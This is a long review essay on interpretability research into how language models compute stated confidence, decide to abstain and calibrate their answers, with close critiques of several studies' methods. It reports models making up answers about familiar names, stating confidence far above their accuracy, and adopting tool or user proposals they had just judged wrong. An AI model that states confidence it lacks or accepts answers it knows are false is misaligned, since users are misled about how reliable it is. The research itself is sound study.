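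*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a related circuit. In the model studied, "can't answer" is the default, and a familiar name switches it off. If the name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact, the default is still switched off and the model makes up an answer.

P(IK) may have the same weakness. Cencerrado and colleagues looked at the birth-year questions on which Mistral 7B scored highest. The correct answers were about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. One of the highest-scoring wrong answers was about A. A. Milne, the author of *Winnie-the-Pooh*, whose birth year the model got wrong by ten years. Recognising a name and retrieving a date are different steps, and in cases like this the score seems to depend on recognising the name.

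## Where does a stated confidence come from?

Unlike P(IK), a stated confidence can include an evaluation of the finished answer, because people usually ask for it after the model has answered. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran and colleagues traced the information behind such statements, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, to compare two hypotheses. Under the *just-in-time* hypothesis, the model works out its confidence only when asked, by looking back at the question and the answer. Under the *cached retrieval* hypothesis, it works out its confidence as it produces the answer, stores the result, and retrieves it when asked.

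### What the model can use at each position

In the main experiment, Gemma read a trivia question, the answer it had given in an earlier run, and a request to say how likely that answer was to be correct. It had to choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1), without any reasoning. The text ran in this order:

question → colon → answer → line break → instructions → final colon → stated confidence

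The line break at the post-answer position comes before the instructions to state a confidence. If information at the line break affects the stated confidence, the model must have computed it before processing those instructions.

Kumaran and colleagues first tested this by steering. They computed a steering direction at each position from 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and 25 it had rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the direction separates high from low confidence rather than right from wrong answers. They then added or subtracted this direction at one layer and position at a time, on 200 new questions.

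| Position | What the model has read | Effect of steering on stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Colon before the answer | Question | None |
| First answer token | Question, start of answer | None |
| Last answer token | Question, answer | Clear |
| Line break | Question, answer | Clear, strongest at layers 21–25 |
| Token after the line break | Question, answer, first token of the instructions | None |
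| Final colon | Everything | Clear, strongest at layers 30–35 |

Steering at the line break changed the stated confidence, which it should not have done if the just-in-time hypothesis were right. It took effect in earlier layers there than at the final colon, as one would expect if the model stores information at the line break and then moves it to the colon. Probes could also read confidence from the token after the line break, where steering had no effect, so probes alone would have identified too many positions as sources of the stated confidence.

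The team studied the line break instead of the last answer token because that token is part of the answer, and a change there might alter the answer's meaning as well as the model's confidence in it. This is a fair reason, but the confidence might still form first at the end of the answer, and the line break might hold a copy.

### Restoring, removing and swapping the stored information

The next experiment tested whether the line break holds enough information to produce the confidence. Kumaran and colleagues took answers in which Gemma had high confidence and replaced the vectors for the answer tokens with averages, so that the model could no longer tell what the answer was. Its stated confidence dropped to the lowest class. They then restored the original vector at a single position and layer. Restoring the line break at layer 25 brought back 24.3% of the lost confidence, and restoring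 the next token brought back nothing. (Restoring the final colon in the late layers brought back nearly all of it, but that is hardly a finding, since the model is about to turn this very vector into its stated confidence.)

This alone doesn't show that the line break stores a level of confidence. The damaged run contained no real answer, so a vector that marked only the presence of a sensible answer might also have raised the confidence from its lowest level.

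They also tried the opposite, replacing the line-break vector with its average over high-confidence and low-confidence answers. This partly disrupted the stated confidence, again most strongly at layer 25. The model therefore uses the line-break vector to state its confidence, but doesn't depend on it entirely.

The objection about sensible answers does not apply to the swap experiment, because both runs contained a sensible answer. The team paired questions matched for question and answer length, then copied the line-break vector from one into the other. Copying a vector from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the stated confidence, and the reverse swap raised it. Both shifts were much larger than those in control swaps between questions of equal confidence. The effect peaked at layer 26 and did not appear at the next token.

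So the vector carries something that changes the confidence Gemma states on an unrelated question. Calling that something "confidence" is still an interpretation. For example, if Gemma tends to give low confidence on questions about obscure people, the donor vector could carry a signal of obscurity that later layers turn into a low number. It could also carry an evaluation of whether the answer fits the question, which would produce the same result.

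### The route from the answer to the report

To trace how information moves between positions, Kumaran and colleagues blocked attention over a stretch of 12 layers, which stops information at one position from reaching another directly. They used a shorter prompt, with only a few tokens between the line break and the final colon, and asked for a single digit from 0 to 9.

Stopping the line break from reading the answer changed the digit in about 20% of cases, with the largest effect around layers 22 to 28. Stopping the final colon from reading the line break changed it in up to 21% of cases, with the largest effect later, around layers 30 to 36. This order suggests that information passes from the answer to the line break and then to the final colon. Stopping the final colon from reading the question or the answer directly changed the digit in about 10% of cases, no more than stopping it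 from reading the token after the line break.

This route accounts for only part of the stated confidence, though. The two main effects were each about ten percentage points above the 10% control, and the digit stayed the same in roughly four out of five cases.

With the original, longer prompt, blocking attention from the final colon to the line break had no effect. Kumaran and colleagues suspect that the information passed indirectly through the instructions, which are more than a hundred tokens long. Another test with the same prompt only partly fits this explanation. When no later position could attend to the answer, 70% of the stated confidences changed. When the line break could attend to it but the positions after it could not, 40% still changed, so for many questions those positions had to attend to the answer too. Some of them are in the instructions, where the model has already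 been told to judge the answer, so it may compute part of its confidence just in time after all. Blocking only the final colon cannot rule this out, because the model could judge the answer at the instruction tokens and pass on the result.

### More than the answer probability?

If stated confidence were a readout of the answer probability, the second should predict the first. Kumaran and colleagues took six measures of the answer's log-probability (the mean, lowest and highest over its tokens, the variance, and the values for the first and last token) and used them together to predict the stated confidence. They explained 10% of the variance. The team then added the activations at the line break and computed the gain:

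R²_unique = R²_both − R²_probability

At layer 40, the activations explained 38% of the variance on top of the 10%. In another analysis, which set the probe's penalty differently, activations alone explained about 75% of the variance at the line break and about 20% at the colon before the answer.

The comparison between 10% and 38% is uneven because the line-break vector consists of thousands of numbers and helps produce the stated confidence, so it should predict that confidence well. The result does show that the answer probability predicts stated confidence badly. This rules out the simplest first-order account, in which the model just reports how probable its words were, but other first-order accounts remain possible. The probability of particular words depends on phrasing as well as on how strongly the model recalled the fact. Stated confidence could depend on recall but not on phrasing,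 and it would then contain a lot of information that the answer probability lacks, even without a second evaluation.

The extra information does not make the stated confidence better at identifying mistakes. The stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71 for correctness, compared with 0.75 for the mean log-probability alone. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) suggests that the extra information concerns the model's readiness to commit to its answer.

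Some of the information behind a stated confidence exists before the model answers. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions and recorded its activations at the colon just before the answer. In a separate pass, they asked the model how confident it was. The earlier activations explained 39% of the variance in its stated confidence, including 27 percentage points that the answer probability could not explain. Activations from the end of the question, before the options appeared, explained almost nothing. The model can compare the options before it chooses one, and this comparison seems to produce information beyond the answer probability. Such information therefore need not come from reviewing a finished answer. This was a probing result, and the study did not test whether these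 activations influence the stated confidence.

### Other models and other questions

The results were similar when the team asked Gemma for a number from 0 to 100 instead of a phrase, and when they tested Qwen 2.5 7B, although steering had weaker effects in Qwen. They were also similar for Gemma on BigMath, a set of mathematics problems, and on MMLU, though the swap in one direction had no significant effect on MMLU, where Gemma had high confidence in nearly everything.

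Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral AI, writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the line break comes after both. Restoring the line break's vector after damage brought back much of the lost confidence, and swaps also shifted the confidence, but replacing the vector with an average had no effect. Probes could read the stated confidence more and more easily as the reasoning went on, and they read it about as well at the last token of the reasoning as at the line break. The line break therefore seems to hold one of several copies, which is enough to change the stated confidence but not necessary for it.

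Kumaran and colleagues tested only a few prompts and did not try paraphrases, or instructions to sound more or less certain. This may matter a good deal, because *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's stated confidence varies so much with the format of the request that one can't treat it as a stable property of the model.

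### Is this a second-order evaluation?

Kumaran and colleagues think a language model's confidence is computed separately from its answer, mainly because the line break and the colon before the answer behave differently in their experiments. The vector at that colon produces the answer's first token. They argue that if stated confidence were a readout of the process that chose the answer, changing this vector should change the stated confidence. Steering, patching and ablating the vector all failed to do so.

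But part of this contrast follows from the architecture. Any computation that takes the finished answer as input has to happen at the last answer token or later, whatever evidence it uses. Suppose a model's recall strongly favours Paris over Lyon and the model writes "Paris". To state a confidence in that answer, the model has to identify, at some later position, which city it wrote and then check how strongly recall favours that city. This check would be first-order even though it would happen after the answer, perhaps at the line break, because it would use only the evidence that produced the choice.

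A transformer also cannot reread its final answer probability. At each layer, a position can read only what earlier positions held at the same depth. The line break gathers its information at around layers 22 to 28 of Gemma's 62, so it can read only a vector from less than halfway through the network at the colon before the answer. If the answer becomes the top candidate only in later layers, as it does in several of the models that Joshi and colleagues and Huang and colleagues studied, the line break cannot read the score that selected it. The null result at the colon is therefore good evidence that stated confidence is not a copy of that score, but weak evidence that it draws on anything independent of the score.

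Kumaran and colleagues say that the computation at the line break happens "automatically". The swaps and blocks show that the model prepares its confidence before reading a request for it, but not that it does so whenever it answers a question. The prompt in this experiment opened by announcing a question and an answer the model had provided before, which might itself lead the model to assess the answer. In the earlier run, Gemma wrote its own answers, but the prompt put the instructions about confidence at the start. Kumaran and colleagues point out that a model reaches the same internal state whether it writes an answer or reads it in a prompt, but this is true only if everything before the answer is the same, and the two prompts differed.

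All the authors work for Google DeepMind, which develops Gemma, as their paper discloses. The Qwen results make it less likely that the findings are specific to one company's model, and related evidence comes from outside Google DeepMind. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, had four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answer questions, recorded the activations at the last answer token, and only then asked whether the answer was correct. A direction learned from mathematics problems predicted the models' "Yes" or "No" on questions about film actors, and vice versa. This held even for answers that the models misjudged, so the direction tracked the models' verdicts rather than whether the answers were correct. Lu did not intervene on the activations, so the direction may not be what produces the verdict. But the result is consistent with the finding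 that the basis for a later judgement is present before anyone asks for it.

### A circuit that favours the model's own answer

Stated confidence is often too high, and knowing where the model stores it does not explain why. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that raise it in two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The models answered factual questions and then stated their confidence as a number from 0 to 99. On questions taken from Google searches, Qwen was right about 20% of the time but stated an average confidence of 76.

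Zhao and colleagues measured confidence using the logits just before the model states its number, which gave them a measure they could trace back through the network. They averaged the logits for six high numbers (70 to 99) and subtracted the average for six low ones (0 to 30). They then took questions the model had got wrong, replaced its answer in the text with the right one, and left everything else unchanged. In some cases the measure fell sharply, so the model was less confident in the right answer than in its own mistake. They used these cases to estimate how much each connection between components contributed to the difference.

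Most of the models' preference for high numbers ran through MLPs and a few attention heads in the middle and late layers. Cutting 3,000 of the more than half a million connections removed 74 to 79% of that preference. In Qwen, eight of the ten most important components on one set of questions were also in the top ten on the other two sets.

The team then tested whether this circuit responds to the truth of an answer. Asked for the occupation of a man named Henry Feilden, Qwen had said "architect". The team had selected questions like this one because replacing the model's answer with the right one, here "politician", should lower the measure. Across these questions, the right answer lowered it by 8.5, a plausible wrong answer such as "priest" by 7.7, and an unrelated phrase such as "board game" by 8.7. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the circuit raises confidence in whatever the model said,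 true or false.

This is close to what a first-order account predicts. Whatever made the model prefer "architect" would still favour "architect" when the model reads its answer back, so every substitute would score lower, including the correct one.

This conclusion is limited, however, because Zhao and colleagues left out of the main analysis the cases in which putting in the right answer raised the model's confidence. When they traced these cases separately, the ten most important components included none of the top ten from the main analysis. In these cases the model seems to recognise a better answer than the one it gave, so they are the place to look for a second-order evaluation. The overconfidence circuit is therefore one influence on the stated confidence, but apparently not the only one.

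Zhao and colleagues also traced the components in Qwen that retrieve the fact itself. The two circuits share only about three of their top ten components. *SCIURus* found shared parts, but it studied a probe's prediction of success rather than a number that the model states. Both findings can be right if the internal signal depends on recall while the stated number mostly follows something else.

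Weakening the circuit lowers the stated confidence. The team computed the average push towards overconfidence in the top ten components and subtracted a fraction of it each time the model stated a number. On the search questions, the best setting cut Qwen's ECE from 0.55 to 0.10. It also cut the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), from 0.49 to 0.16. However, a model that is right 20% of the time and states 20% for every answer also has a Brier score of 0.16. Most of the improvement could therefore come from lowering the stated confidence on all answers, with little gain in telling right answers from wrong ones.

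### Are accuracy and stated confidence at right angles?

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, offer another explanation of overconfidence. They argue that a model has good information about its own accuracy but bases its stated confidence on something else. They gave a model the same problems under two prompts. One asked only for a solution, and they used the share of correct solutions over 50 attempts as the model's true accuracy on that problem. The other told the model not to attempt the problem, only to rate from 0 to 100 how confident it was that it could solve it.

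In Qwen2.5-7B, linear probes predicted accuracy on new problems with an R² of 0.55 and stated confidence with an R² of 0.85. The two probes used almost unrelated directions. The cosine between their weights was below 0.04 at every layer, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction.

Perpendicular directions can still carry the same information. If one number in the residual stream held an estimate of accuracy and another held an exact copy of it, the two directions would be perpendicular but the signals would be identical. Almost any two unrelated directions are also close to perpendicular in a space of thousands of dimensions. Miao and Ungar therefore ran a more informative test, using only the ten directions that best predict accuracy to predict stated confidence. This would have worked well if one signal were a copy of the other, but the R² was at most about 0.06, so the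 signals barely overlap.

This geometry may simply restate the miscalibration rather than explain it. If a model's stated confidence hardly varies with its accuracy, probes trained to predict the two will find different directions, whatever the cause. The result also depends on the method. When Miao and Ungar instead found the directions by subtracting averages (for high- and low-confidence problems, and for high- and low-accuracy problems), the cosine between them under the confidence-only prompt rose to 0.26.

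Miao and Ungar report a sharper contrast when one prompt asks for both a confidence and a solution. The same two directions then pointed partly opposite ways, with a cosine as low as −0.63. They call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that solving the problem disturbs the confidence. But the combined prompt they print asks for the confidence first, and they recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had reasoned about anything. If the effect is real, it comes from the model being about to solve the problem.

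The timing also limits what the study can show about the post-answer position. In both conditions the model states its confidence before it has an answer, so the confidence is a forecast, like P(IK).

Miao and Ungar changed the model's stated confidence by intervening on its activations. They first asked for confidence under 11 versions of the prompt, one of which told the model that it was extremely uncertain about its mathematical abilities. For each problem, they subtracted the average activation when the stated confidence was low from the average when it was high. Adding or subtracting the resulting direction moved Mistral-7B's average confidence on mathematics problems from 65% to as low as 23% or as high as 99%. A direction computed from mathematics also worked on trivia and general knowledge. Because the differences within each problem came from instructions about how confident to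 be, the direction may control how confident the model sounds more than how it assesses the problem. Kumaran and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using differences in confidence between questions that arose without such instructions.

Finally, Miao and Ungar linked the two signals artificially. For each problem, their system takes the accuracy probe's output as a target and steers the model just enough to make it state that number. This lowered the ECE on mathematics problems from 35 to 3 percentage points in Mistral-7B, from 15 to 4 in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 36 to 11 in Qwen2.5-7B. These results show that a model's activations contain enough information for a much better calibrated confidence than the one it states. Anyone who only wanted a calibrated number, though, could print the probe's output directly. Because the probe supplies the information, the experiment doesn't show that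 the model has its own route from one signal to the other.

### Uncertain words and uncertain numbers

People express uncertainty in words more often than in numbers, and a language model may produce the two differently. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) tested this in Qwen3-4B with 450 short logic stories. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box. If the story rules out red and white, the pencil *is* in the blue box. If it rules out only white, the pencil *might* be there. The model could express its certainty by its choice of verb, by answering "I don't know", or by rating its confidence from 1 to 5.

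The model nearly always expressed certainty when the story settled the matter. When the story did not, the model was still wrongly certain in 14% of cases when it used verbs, 27% when it could say "I don't know", and 80% when it used numbers. The 80% figure may exaggerate the problem. The team counted only a 5 as certain, and the prompt asked for confidence in "the answer to the yes/no question" without first having the model answer it, so a model that was sure the question had no definite answer might reasonably say 5.

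To find the mechanism, Mazzaccara and colleagues used transcoders, which approximate what an MLP does with many simple features. They looked for features in layers 20 to 29 that were more active in certain or uncertain stories and that also pushed the model towards words such as "is" or "might". Switching off the 20 most important features for uncertainty on stories where the model had rightly said "might" reduced its accuracy from 99% to 0%. Switching off the 20 most important features for certainty changed nothing, and neither did switching off random ones. Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that certain wording is the default, supported by many shared features, and that the model uses uncertain wording only when a few dedicated features are strong enough to override it.

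This is the reverse of the circuit Anthropic found for questions about names, where "can't answer" is the default. The models and tasks differ, and there is no reason to expect every kind of doubt to have the same default.

Strengthening the same 20 features corrected 32 of the 34 wording errors. It also turned 30 of 82 wrongly definite answers into "I don't know", so the features are not tied to particular words like "might". But it corrected only one of 241 errors with numbers. Mazzaccara and colleagues attribute this to the high probability the model already gave to 5, which averaged 0.95 in these cases. That is probably not the whole explanation, because a shift of about 3 in the logits is enough to overturn a probability of 0.95. On the wording errors, the boost produced a shift of about 5, raising the average probability of an uncertain verb from 0.11 to 0.95. The average for 5 may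 hide many cases much closer to 1, but it seems more likely that these features have little influence on the number. If so, a method that makes this model say "might" at the right moments would leave its numerical confidence about as unreliable as before.

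## Does a stated confidence track being right or being ready to commit?

The confidence a model states contains information that its answer probability lacks, but this extra information does not help identify wrong answers. Kumaran tested whether it instead predicts if the model will keep its answer when given a chance to withdraw it. If it does, "almost certain" is a better guide to whether the model will keep its answer than to whether the answer is right, and users who read it as an estimate of accuracy will be misled.

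### Two things a confidence can predict

The design follows the earlier rat experiment, in which an animal made a choice and then either waited for its reward or gave up. A model first answers a question. In a separate run, it reads the question and its own answer and rates its confidence, using one of ten phrases or a number from 0 to 100. In another run, it reads both again and decides whether to show the answer to a user (commit) or say "I don't know" (abstain). The prompts for answering and rating do not mention abstention. The decision prompt includes a warning that some questions have no correct option and that it is better to be safe than sorry, but a neutral version omits this warning.

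Kumaran scored the same confidence values against both outcomes. The AUROC for correctness compares right answers with wrong ones, as before. The AUROC for abstention compares answers the model commits to with answers it withholds. The measure of interest is the difference:

gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

The table gives both AUROCs for four models that answer without reasoning first. The questions come from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions that Kumaran used in a four-option version.

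| Model | Stated confidence: correctness | Stated confidence: abstention | Answer probability: correctness | Answer probability: abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

The gap for stated confidence averaged +0.16 over 46 combinations of model, benchmark, prompt and rating format. Answer probability was available in 23 combinations, and its gap averaged close to zero, though the table shows clear positive gaps in Gemma 3 and GPT-4o.

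Whether a model withheld an answer was only loosely related to whether the answer was right. GPT-4o withheld 65% of its right answers on SimpleQA and 85% of its wrong ones. Gemma 4 withheld 14% and 17%, so a signal could predict its decisions very well and still barely distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Could abstention be a cut-off on a noisy estimate?

A positive gap can arise without a separate readiness to commit. Suppose a model makes a rough estimate of its chance of being right, states that estimate, and abstains whenever the estimate is below 60%. Its stated confidence would then predict abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but might predict correctness with an AUROC of only 0.6 because the estimate is rough. The gap would be 0.4, even though the model estimated only its chance of being right.

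Kumaran compares this account with one in which stated confidence also contains a component that affects the decision and has nothing to do with correctness. To tell them apart, one would subtract the evidence about correctness from the stated confidence and see what the remainder predicts. Nobody can measure that evidence directly, so Kumaran used the answer probability as a stand-in, because it was the best available predictor of correctness in these models. For each model and benchmark, Kumaran fitted a straight line that predicts stated confidence from answer probability, and kept what the line could not explain:

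remainder = stated confidence − (α + β × answer probability)

Kumaran argues that, on the noisy-estimate account, the part of stated confidence not shared with answer probability is only measurement noise and should predict neither correctness nor abstention. Across eight combinations of model and benchmark, that part predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). The part of answer probability not shared with stated confidence predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63). Each signal therefore helps predict abstention beyond what the other does, but only answer probability's separate part also predicts correctness.

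The size of the effect depends on the model and the rating format. When GPT-4o rated its confidence in phrases on SimpleQA, the subtraction reduced the AUROC for abstention from 0.71 to 0.54, close to the chance level of 0.5. When it rated its confidence in numbers, the AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.68.

The test rules out less than it seems to. In the noisy-estimate account as Kumaran sets it up, the model abstains when its stated confidence, including the noise, falls below the cut-off. The noise therefore affects the decision, so the remainder will predict abstention even on this account. If the evidence and the noise both follow bell curves, the noise has a third of the evidence's standard deviation, and the model abstains on half its answers, the noise alone predicts abstention with an AUROC of about 0.64 and correctness with an AUROC of 0.5. This is almost exactly what Kumaran found.

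Noise that affects only the rating can't explain the result, so something unrelated to correctness must influence both the rating and the decision. It could be a readiness to commit or a mistake in the model's estimate of its own accuracy. For example, a model that wrongly treats a date as well established will state high confidence in it and commit to it. Kumaran allows for some of this, claiming only that stated confidence follows the model's later behaviour more closely than it follows the truth, and does not deny that it is a form of confidence.

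The prompts may also contribute to the link. The rating prompt and the decision prompt open with the same sentence and show the model its earlier answer, whereas the answer probability comes from a run in which the model has not answered yet. Anything the model computes when it rereads that answer can therefore affect both the rating and the decision.

### How good a stand-in is the answer probability?

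The remainder did not reliably predict correctness better than chance, with AUROCs from 0.40 to 0.58. It should have if stated confidence contained much evidence about correctness that the answer probability missed. Kumaran emphasizes the values below 0.5, where answers with a low remainder were more likely to be right but the model was more likely to withhold them.

But subtraction alone can produce such a reversal. Suppose stated confidence depends only on how familiar a topic is, while answer probability depends on both familiarity and real evidence for the answer. Subtracting a multiple of the answer probability removes the familiarity, but it also subtracts evidence that the stated confidence never contained, so the remainder is lowest where the evidence is strongest. If the stated confidence did contain a modest amount of real evidence, the same effect could hide it by pulling an AUROC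 of 0.55 down to 0.5. The figure of 0.49 therefore depends on the choice of stand-in.

Without any subtraction, phrase ratings separated right answers from wrong ones poorly (0.53 to 0.65 across the eight combinations) and commitment from abstention better (0.65 to 0.80). When Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that depends on whether the answer was correct, the rest kept most of its power to predict abstention. This confirms that stated confidence doesn't predict the decision mainly by distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, but the same would be true of a model that based its decisions on a poor estimate of its own accuracy.

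The stand-in is even weaker in models that reason before answering. By the time such a model writes its final answer, its reasoning has usually determined what that answer will be, so the answer's probability is close to 1 whether it is right or wrong. On two benchmarks, Kumaran therefore cut the reasoning off at 95% of its length, made the model give its current answer, and used that answer's probability. On a harder set of multiple-choice questions, the model often had not settled on an answer by then, so Kumaran measured the probability after the reasoning had ended. Stated confidence predicted correctness better than these measures in four of the seven combinations that had both.

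The gap was just as clear in reasoning models. For stated confidence, it was positive in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median of +0.16. After Kumaran controlled for correctness and answer probability, stated confidence kept a median of 87% of its power to predict abstention. This is weak support for a separate component, because correctness and answer probability are poor measures of the evidence, and controlling for them leaves most of its influence in place.

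### Reading the decision before the model makes it

Kumaran also trained a linear probe on Gemma 4 31B's activations just after its answer, when the text contained the question, the options and the answer but no mention of abstaining. The probe predicted whether the model would later commit or abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with about 0.82 for the three measures of confidence combined (phrases, numbers and answer probability). A probe for correctness reached 0.66, no better than those measures did at predicting correctness. At the last token of the question, before the options, the probes reached 0.68 for the decision and 0.53 for correctness. Gemma 3 27B gave similar results after the answer, at 0.95 and 0.64.

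So the model has computed most of what determines its decision before it processes the text that introduces the decision. This fits the earlier finding that the basis for a stated confidence is already present at this position. The contrast between 0.94 and 0.66 is less informative. These models always output their top-scoring token, so the text alone determines the decision, and by the post-answer position the model has already processed everything specific to that question. Whether the answer is right depends on facts the model may not have learned. A model that based every decision on its best estimate of correctness would show the same contrast if its estimates were poor.

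The two probes' directions are nearly at right angles (cosine −0.01). As with Miao and Ungar's probes, this is weak evidence that the signals are separate, but it shows that the decision probe is not a more precise version of the correctness probe. The decision probe's readings fell into two clusters, the smaller containing about 16% of the answers, close to the 15% that the model withheld. Kumaran takes the clusters as a sign that the model has already sorted its answers into two kinds, but a probe trained to separate two groups tends to produce such clusters.

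To test for a causal role, Kumaran steered the model along two directions taken from the post-answer position. One separated high from low stated confidence, and the other separated high from low answer probability. Kumaran used only correct answers. The two directions partly overlapped (a cosine of 0.35 to 0.48 in the relevant layers), so Kumaran removed from each the part that lay along the other, then added the remainder at the final token of the decision prompt.

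Steering Gemma 4 towards low stated confidence increased abstention. Steering it the other way reduced abstention slightly, perhaps because the model rarely abstained to begin with. Because the effects were opposite, the steering was probably not just disrupting the model. But steering with the part specific to answer probability changed abstention too, so the decision responds to both stated confidence and answer probability. Kumaran steered the model where it is about to output "commit" or "abstain", so the result shows that the stated-confidence direction can bias the decision, but not that the model normally carries this information from the post-answer position to the decision.

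In Gemma 3, the two directions had a cosine of about 0.80, which made them too similar for the same test. High stated confidence and high answer probability look much alike in that model after the answer, which is evidence against a general separation between them.

### Steering before the answer

An earlier study gives more direct evidence that confidence influences abstention. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, September 2026), Kumaran and colleagues asked four models multiple-choice questions twice, first with four options and then with a fifth option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions and answered 69% of the rest correctly, compared with 64% when it had to answer every question. The answer probability from the first round predicted abstention in the second much better than the question's difficulty,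 its topic, or how easily one could look up the answer. Stated confidence improved the prediction in all four models, even though it was worse than the answer probability at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The team then steered Gemma 3 27B at the last token before its response. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions under the strongest push towards low confidence, about 28% without steering, and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. Between those extremes, the accuracy of the answers it gave fell only from 59% to 54%, although it answered nearly three times as many questions.

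This effect is large, but the direction does not represent confidence alone. The team found the direction by comparing questions on which the best real option beat the abstain option by a wide margin with questions on which the margin was small, so it also represents answering as opposed to abstaining. In a statistical analysis, the team attributes 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from the abstain option to the real ones. But the model abstains when the abstain option has the highest probability, so this explanation comes close to restating the outcome.

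Better evidence that models use their confidence comes from another part of the study, in which models were told to answer only if they were more than a given percentage sure. At each threshold, the answer probability from the first round, when they could not abstain, still predicted whether they answered. When DeepSeek's confidence was 80%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a threshold of about 76%, close to the 80% that the instruction implies. For GPT-4o at the same confidence, that threshold was 46%, so it often abstained when the instruction called for an answer.

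### Do visible options explain the conflict?

Steering just before the answer strongly affected abstention in this experiment. Yet in their study of how models compute stated confidence, Kumaran and colleagues found that steering, patching and ablating the token before the answer did not change the confidence the same model then stated. The main experiments in that study used open trivia questions, whereas the abstention experiment showed the model answer options that it could compare before responding.

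The options do seem to affect how well the activations at this position predict stated confidence, since the predictions were better for multiple-choice questions than for open ones. But the effects of steering probably depend on a simpler difference, the position where the model expresses its judgement. In the abstention experiment, the model outputs its choice to abstain at the token before the answer. In the other study, it outputs its confidence at a much later token, the final colon, and steering worked there as well. Steering was also most effective at similar layers, 30 to 35 at the final colon and around 31 in the abstention experiment. Both studies may have found that one can change a judgement by steering the activations at the position where the model is about to express it.

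An experiment could separate the two explanations by steering the model at the token before a multiple-choice answer, keeping the answer the same, and asking the model later in the same text how confident it is. If the stated confidence changed, the visible options would matter. If it didn't, the difference would lie in where the model expresses its judgement.

Results from the same position also complicate the idea that a readiness to commit forms after the answer. Kumaran and colleagues recorded activations there in the first round, when the model could not abstain. After controlling for stated confidence and answer probability, these activations predicted abstention in the second round with an AUROC of 0.77. Controlling for the probabilities of all four options as well made little difference. What a correctness probe detected there, beyond the two confidence measures, predicted abstention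 only at about chance level (0.51). So part of what decides whether the model will abstain is present once it has read the options. Kumaran's later comparison with the last token of the question could not detect this, because that token comes before the options.

### Delegating to a teammate

Prompts that ask about confidence, or that urge caution, may lead a model to imitate a careful speaker. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2026) avoids both kinds of prompt by using a game. A model first sees how well a simulated teammate does on 50 questions. It then either answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, with the goal of getting as many right as possible as a team. To do well, the model has to answer the questions it can and pass on those it can't, but it doesn't have to state its confidence.

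Ackerman tested 17 models from seven providers, comparing their choices about whether to delegate with their answers to the same questions outside the game. After accounting for visible signs of difficulty, the correlations between delegation and the models' own correctness or uncertainty were at most about 0.3 to 0.5, and they varied between sets of questions. Models also relied heavily on those visible signs. Newer models did better, and the tested models, such as GPT-4.1 and Grok 3, are no longer among the most capable, so the figures may understate what current models can do.

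*Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the project, reports that eight of 11 models gained accuracy from delegating on multiple-choice science questions, but only two did on factual questions with short answers. When the researchers added answer options to the factual questions, several of the models that had not gained from delegating now did. Removing the options from the science questions had the opposite effect.

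Much of this difference came from how often models delegated. Grok 3 delegated too much and GPT-4.1 too little, and either can cancel the gain in accuracy even if the model has a useful sense of which questions it can answer. The researchers therefore also calculated the correlation between each model's choice to answer or delegate and whether it had been right outside the game. This correlation differed much less between formats. For most models it was above zero in every format, though it never exceeded 0.32. Visible options can thus help a model act on its confidence, but a model can have that confidence without seeing them.

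The limited correlations fit the weak link between abstention and correctness in Kumaran's experiments. In both cases, models act on a signal that partly reflects their knowledge, but the other factors in their decisions have little to do with whether they are right.

### When the verdict does not control the answer

If a model's report and its decision come from one internal state, they should agree in other situations too. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found that the two can diverge almost completely. They studied what twelve models do when a tool or a user proposes an answer, such as a calculator returning 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, when the correct result is 127. In separate trials, they measured whether a model could tell that a proposed answer was wrong and whether it used that answer anyway.

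In one type of problem, the task was to find true or false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions, which makes a wrong proposal easy to check. Models adopted 93 to 100% of the proposals they had correctly rejected when asked to judge them. One model rejected every faulty proposal and then adopted all of them.

What did affect adoption was how probable the proposed answer already was for the model. Kawada and Kellis describe the odds between the proposal and the model's own answer as

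log(new odds) = *w* × log(old odds) + push from the proposal

A reasoner who followed Bayes' rule would have a *w* of 1, but in arithmetic the models' values were between 0.20 and 0.65. If a model originally favoured 127 over 137 by eight to one, a *w* of 0.5 reduces this to about 2.8 to one, so a push that triples the odds of 137 would overturn it. The model's original answer distribution still influences what it accepts, though less than it should, while its explicit verdict may have no influence.

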